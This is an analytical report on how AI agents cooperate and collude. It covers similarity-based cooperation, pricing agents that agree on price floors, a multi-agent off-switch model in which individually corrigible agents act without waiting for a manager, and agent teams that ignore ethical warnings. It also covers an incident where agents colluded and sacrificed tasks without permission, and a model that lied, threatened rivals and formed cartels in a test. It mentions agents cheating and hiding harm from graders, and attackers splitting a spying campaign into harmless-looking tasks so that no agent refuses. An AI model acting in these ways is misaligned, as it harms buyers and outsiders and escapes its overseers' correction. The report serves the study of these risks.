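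The choice of language mattered more than the difference between students and AI agents. The most popular principle won in 88% of the English groups and 50% of the Spanish ones. All 14 Chinese-model groups that rejected it chose to maximise the lowest income instead. Similar agents may therefore agree easily on a norm that would have been different if their designer had picked another model or written the prompt in another language.

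Likeness also gives AI agents a reason to cooperate that people rarely have, because each can take its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that the other player was very similar. This reasoning becomes less reliable in larger groups. Suppose each agent thinks that if it changed its choice, any other agent would change too with probability b. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a stable group of n agents, each agent's payoff falls short of what it would get from the best choice all could make together by at most (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) times its payoff range. With b = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of the range for two agents but 37% for ten. These are worst-case limits, and the shortfall is smaller in some games. In their experiments, though, cooperating on the basis of similarity was also much harder for models when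 there were more than two players.

Kundu and colleagues then measured similarity instead of making up a score. They compared how models answered moral dilemmas, personality tests, decision problems and very hard exam questions. In a second version, each model read another model's answers and explanations and judged how similar the two were, without seeing its own answers again. The models then played a prisoner's dilemma, knowing only the score. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved on average:

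| Basis of the score | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality tests | 71% | 63% |
| Decision problems | 43% | 55% |
| Hard exam questions | 2% | 62% |

The models answered the exam questions so differently that their measured similarity was low, and they defected almost every time. When they judged the similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and cooperated. Some of this cooperation was based on a similarity that their answers didn't support, so an agent that only sounded similar might be able to exploit it.

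The source of the score made little difference to the models. Gemini and Claude models cooperated more when the score was higher, even when told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such a score as meaningless, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make a similar mistake. In a 2004 study that Kundu and colleagues cite, people were more helpful to a stranger who seemed to share their birthday.

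Similarity alone doesn't make agents cooperate. Anthropic describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which its agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Similar agents can agree more easily, but when they all make the same bad choice, there may be no agent left to correct it.

### Copying agents and rewriting their goals

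People pass on norms slowly, and as Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, each person combines what they learn from many others, often copying it inexactly. A company can give every copy of an agent the same norm at once. This makes cooperation easier if the norm is good, but it also removes much of the variation through which human groups discover better norms.

Tewolde notes that users and companies may copy the agents that earn the most. CoopEval's simulated selection showed that this copying can spread either selfishness or cooperation, depending on the rules. Human groups also imitate successful members, but an AI population could change much faster.

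Forking, which means splitting one running agent into several with the same memories, creates a problem with no close human parallel. Suppose ten agents vote on how to share a resource, and one owner forks its agent into eleven. That owner now controls 11 of 20 votes. A village can give each household one vote because nobody can create ten more households overnight. It also isn't obvious whether all eleven agents should inherit the original's reputation. Forking makes self-government harder unless the group counts owners instead of agents or sets some other limit.

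Developers and users can also rewrite an agent's goals more easily than anyone can change a human team's values. This makes cooperation easier when one company controls the whole group. In one test, for example, Choudhury and colleagues eliminated harmful favours between coding agents with a single instruction.

Between agents with different owners, the same flexibility makes trust harder. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt can help people cooperate because they are hard to fake or switch off. Others can rely on a person with a conscience even when that person could gain by cheating. But an AI agent that cooperated before may have received new instructions since. Tewolde also doubts that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff would survive strong pressure to perform better. However, an owner can let others inspect an agent's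 code and instructions, which they cannot do with a person's motives. This helps only if they can verify that the agent they are dealing with is running with that code and those instructions.

### The cost of communication

AI agents can send long messages almost instantly and keep exact records of them, but this does not necessarily make discussing a plan easier for them than for people. Anthropic's researchers point out that passing information to another agent takes about as much effort as acting on it, since the agent has to process text in both cases. People in an organisation may spend a long time in meetings because a few hours of discussion can save months of misdirected work. If explaining a small repair takes an agent as much effort as making it, delegating the repair may save time but not effort.

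Even a message written only once can create a lot of work, because every recipient has to read it. If ten agents each send a 1,000-word report to the other nine, they have to read 90,000 words in total. This work can outweigh the benefits of communicating, as it did in the COOP² experiments, where GPT-5.4 teams scored far lower when they discussed their plans.

How much communication helps agents depends on the task. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, Anthropic's agents with a shared forum found security flaws about as efficiently as agents working alone. Easy messaging helps agents share what they know, but it doesn't ensure that they send the right information or act on it.

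### When people and AI agents share a group

Many AI agents will have to cooperate with people as well as with one another. Earlier studies often found that people cooperate less with a machine than with another person. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an online experiment with 236 participants that tested whether the same happens in a group.

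Groups of three people and a simple program played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player could contribute up to 100 tokens per round. The game multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player who contributed a token got back 0.375 of it. Some groups were told that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings.

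The label made almost no difference. Contributions in both conditions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to about 30 to 40. On average, people in groups with a supposed AI contributed 0.4 tokens less, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. They chose that limit after registering their study plan, which makes it less convincing. Whichever label the fourth player had, people contributed more when the rest of the group had contributed more in the previous round, the kind of conditional behaviour that Bicchieri's account predicts.

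The label didn't noticeably affect people's ideas about the norm either. In both conditions, they considered it very inappropriate to contribute nothing and thought that others expected them to give slightly more than the group actually gave. After the game, people in the two conditions were about equally likely to cooperate with a member of their group in a single prisoner's dilemma. But those in the AI condition reported feeling slightly less need to match what the group expected, and they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate.

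Mutzner and colleagues call this result "bounded" because the players couldn't tell who had contributed what. Even the program's strategy had no clear effect, although a program that contributed 100 tokens instead of nothing added 37.5 tokens to everyone's earnings in that round. The experiment therefore can't show how people would treat an AI they had seen free-riding. It also tested only how people respond to the AI label, since the supposed AI was a fixed program and not a language model.

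The make-up of the group may matter too. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kinga Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Allowing players to punish one another increased cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another.

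## When agents that cooperate cause harm

Sharing an objective makes a group of agents more effective at pursuing it, even when that harms someone outside the group. Suppose five agents share the goal of buying a painting cheaply. If they bid against one another, the price reaches 100. If four stay out, the fifth gets the painting for 60, and the seller loses the 40 that the group saves. Agents can also cooperate against outsiders without being given a shared goal.

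### Sellers that stop competing

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, competition should push the selling price down almost to the wholesale price, because a seller that charges more loses its customers to one that charges slightly less. But when the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

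Selfish sellers can have good reason to keep prices high. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 16 and split the sales equally, so each earns an average of 2 for every item the group sells. If one cuts its price to 15.99, it makes the next sale and earns 5.99. But if the others then drop their prices to 10, it earns nothing from later sales. Over ten sales, keeping the price at 16 earns each seller 20, while undercutting earns about 6. Repetition supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, but here buyers pay 6 more for every item than they would at a price of 10.

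The sign of collusion is that prices stay high. Matching prices aren't enough, because sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to what they paid. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses price levels to identify collusion. Three sellers paid 10 for each item and could exchange non-binding messages over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. None of the prompts mentioned collusion. With so few runs, the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

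Cooperation between agents can also harm another agent. In a second test by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C shared a processor. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In the original order, all three could have finished their first job, but none could have afforded the second. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to move each other forward. They used all 20 cheap hours and each finished both jobs, while B could not afford to finish either. An $80 fee for each move shortened the alliance.

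Across their experiments, Huang and colleagues found that telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough if the agents still benefited from colluding and nothing in the system prevented it.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Well-behaved agents may cause such problems even without the sellers' selfish goals, because a group can lack a good property that all of its members have. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

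The standard model of corrigibility is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. Acting has the same value for the agent and the person, but the agent doesn't know exactly what that value is. If it waits, the person can block a harmful action, but may also make a mistake. The agent is corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as either alternative.

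Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent then waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to act or switch itself off without asking.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to several agents. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each would be worth alone. The manager knows the true values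 but sometimes chooses badly. The agents expect these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 has the same expected payoffs when agent 1 is off, so each agent is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting, so it acts too. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch their campaigns without asking.

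This is because waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. When agent 2 acts, agent 1's choice changes the result by (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Under the single-agent formula, it should wait only if the expected difference is at most 0.32/2 = 0.16.

Both agents receive the same payoff, so the conflict comes entirely from their different beliefs about the campaigns. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible as a group if the value of their actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. But this result is fragile. If each action is worth 0.4 on average but the two together are worth an extra 0.15, an agent whose partner acts expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

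The model assumes that agents choose at the same moment, have fixed beliefs and can't communicate. Communication could help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so each system would wait if it were sure the other would. In the advertising example, that assurance wouldn't be enough, because agent 1 prefers to act even when agent 2 waits.

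### Teams that behave worse than their members

A team can also behave badly because nobody considers the whole task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a situation based on a real case where a US federal agency took action against a company. In two others, a software team built a program. The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

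Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as fully ethical, but this explains only part of the difference. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the original scale of 1 to 7, and 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals also gave the teams lower ethics scores, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

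The teams lost sight of ethics when they divided the work. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, while those with a narrow one, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering the proposal's effects. One software task was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

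Members that noticed a problem often failed to correct it. In the consultancy, other agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. Its reviewer had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the inconsistency. Having a reviewer may even make things worse if each agent assumes somebody else is responsible for ethics.

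A newer model reduced the problem in some tasks. The table shows the average score of teams minus that of single agents:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Treating sepsis within a budget | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

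With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in two settings, along with most of the teams' business advantage. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by about the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. Teams are not always less ethical than their members, but a developer can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent.

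People can exploit this weakness. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, so no agent had reason to refuse its part.

### Why agents helped one another without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone on security tests helped one another, some to the detriment of their own task, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

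Self-interest can explain much of the helping, because agents that were stuck could use what others had found. It doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own results.

One explanation is that the agents had learned to help during training on a group reward. OpenAI believes that unauthorised collaboration began as "generalization from multi-agent training". OpenAI doesn't mention a shared reward in that statement, but such a reward could have this effect. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of correct answers in the group. An agent that gives up its own answer so that two others can succeed raises everyone's reward by 1, including its own. It might keep doing this later, when only its own answer counts.

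The agents may instead have learned to obey. Training as a subagent could teach a model to treat any agent's instructions as its own task. Anderson writes that OpenAI considers subagent training an important reason the agents deferred to one another. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted whether an action was within its task but went ahead after another agent told it to.

A third possibility is that the agents were imitating people. Training text contains many stories about loyalty and sacrifice. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), which covered an earlier study, raised the same possibility about apparent loyalty between agents.

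The three explanations make different predictions about when an agent will sacrifice its own result:

| Explanation | What should make a sacrifice more likely | When the behaviour should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Group reward | A larger benefit to the group, even if nobody asks | After training with a shared reward |
| Learned obedience | An instruction, even if the group gains little | After training as a subagent |
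| Human examples | A situation that resembles human stories of loyalty | Before either kind of training |

Researchers could test these predictions by training copies of one model in different ways, then varying the benefit to the group and whether another agent gives an order. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. *Liquid Intelligence*, a blog post about the incident, quotes the reasoning of an agent that agreed to a sacrifice. The agent wrote that it should obey the collective and that the resulting information would be valuable to many others, so its reasoning fits the first two explanations.

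Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, which suggests that human examples weren't the only cause. Complex cheating also increased during that run, so agents may have learned to communicate because it helped them cheat.

*Liquid Intelligence* argues against group reward as the explanation because OpenAI's Sol model, from the incident, behaved much like the older GPT-4.1-nano when it played a public goods game with copies of itself. This is weak evidence, because a model could learn to cooperate on long tasks without changing how it plays a short game for points. The post suggests instead that models don't clearly distinguish their own work from that of other agents. Training rewards the model that produces a text, whichever agent's task the text serves, so an agent may treat another agent's goal as part of its own work.

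The right remedy depends on the cause. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help if the agents were too obedient. That training would do less to stop an agent that works out for itself that the group would benefit. Whatever the cause, it didn't affect every agent equally. Some refused to join in because they considered the group's actions unethical.

### Three remedies and what they cost

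Using different models can prevent all the agents from making the same mistake. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents with the same base model may fail together, and Anderson recommends that the model monitoring a group should come from a different family. How much this helps depends on how closely the models' mistakes are related. If two models each miss a fraction p of harmful actions, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same action with probability

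p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the earlier example of two checkers that each miss 1% of harmful actions, a correlation of 0.2 between their misses raises the share that both miss from one in 10,000 to about one in 480. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so a designer should measure the correlation instead of assuming it is zero.

A mixed group may also find it harder to work together, because models from the same family match one another's choices more often and different models can settle on different conventions. Mixing models does not remove the incentive to collude either. Any seller that can read the public listings can match a high price, whichever company trained it.

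Another remedy is to limit whom agents may help, but a strict limit can leave an agent unable to finish its own work, as the experiment with Alice and Bob showed. It could also make agents more likely to ignore ethical warnings. The agents in Shen and colleagues' teams did so partly because they were concentrating on their own tasks. A safer rule would restrict what agents may do for one another but still require them to pass warnings on to a person.

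Designers can also judge a group's norms by standards from outside it. An agreement on price floors can look fair to every seller, and the sellers' owners might approve because they profit from it. People can see the harm only if they compare the price with the wholesale price or consider the buyers. Shen and colleagues used outside standards when they based their tasks on government enforcement actions and scored the finished proposals. Judging the finished work is important because each agent's contribution may look harmless on its own.

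Choosing a standard and reliably measuring agents against it are both difficult. Anthropic's principles are a reasonable test of whether Claude behaves as its developer intended, but OpenAI didn't train its models to follow them, so Shen and colleagues also scored those models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Their automatic ethics scores had a correlation of only 0.57 with human ratings, so the automatic scores are more useful for comparing averages than for judging a single proposal. Anderson warns that if developers reward agents for satisfying a grader, the agents may learn to hide harmful behaviour from it, or even collude to do so.

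### Less collusion, more conflict

Measures against collusion often make agents less able or less willing to cooperate, which also affects the cooperation that people want. The sellers in Anthropic's experiment couldn't openly agree on price floors without a private channel. But agents in another Anthropic experiment flooded a job queue with requests when they had no way to coordinate their use of it. Hiding the public listings would make it harder for sellers to match prices, but buyers need those listings to find the cheapest offer.

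Teaching agents to distrust one another involves a similar choice. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests from other agents, of which 990 are legitimate and 10 are part of a harmful plan. If it judges 90% of each kind correctly, it refuses 9 harmful requests but also 99 legitimate ones. The refusals are worthwhile only if helping with a harmful request does more than 11 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one. That may be true for an agent that controls a payment system, but not for one that formats reports.

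Training agents to resist exploitation can also make them more aggressive. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending machine businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Conflict and collusion increased together in this case, because an agent determined to make money may threaten some rivals and make deals with others.

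Rewarding agents for their individual contributions could make them less willing to sacrifice their own results for an unauthorised group, but Anderson expects that it could also lead them to exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't take the credit. Hiding work also makes it harder for team-mates to avoid duplicating it.

Narrower restrictions should do less damage to useful cooperation. For example, a marketplace could let sellers' agents discuss delivery times but not prices, and keep a record of their messages for an outside auditor. The agents could then still schedule their trucks to use a shared loading bay at different times. But they could also match a high price they can all see without discussing it, so the auditor would also have to compare the sellers' prices with their costs.
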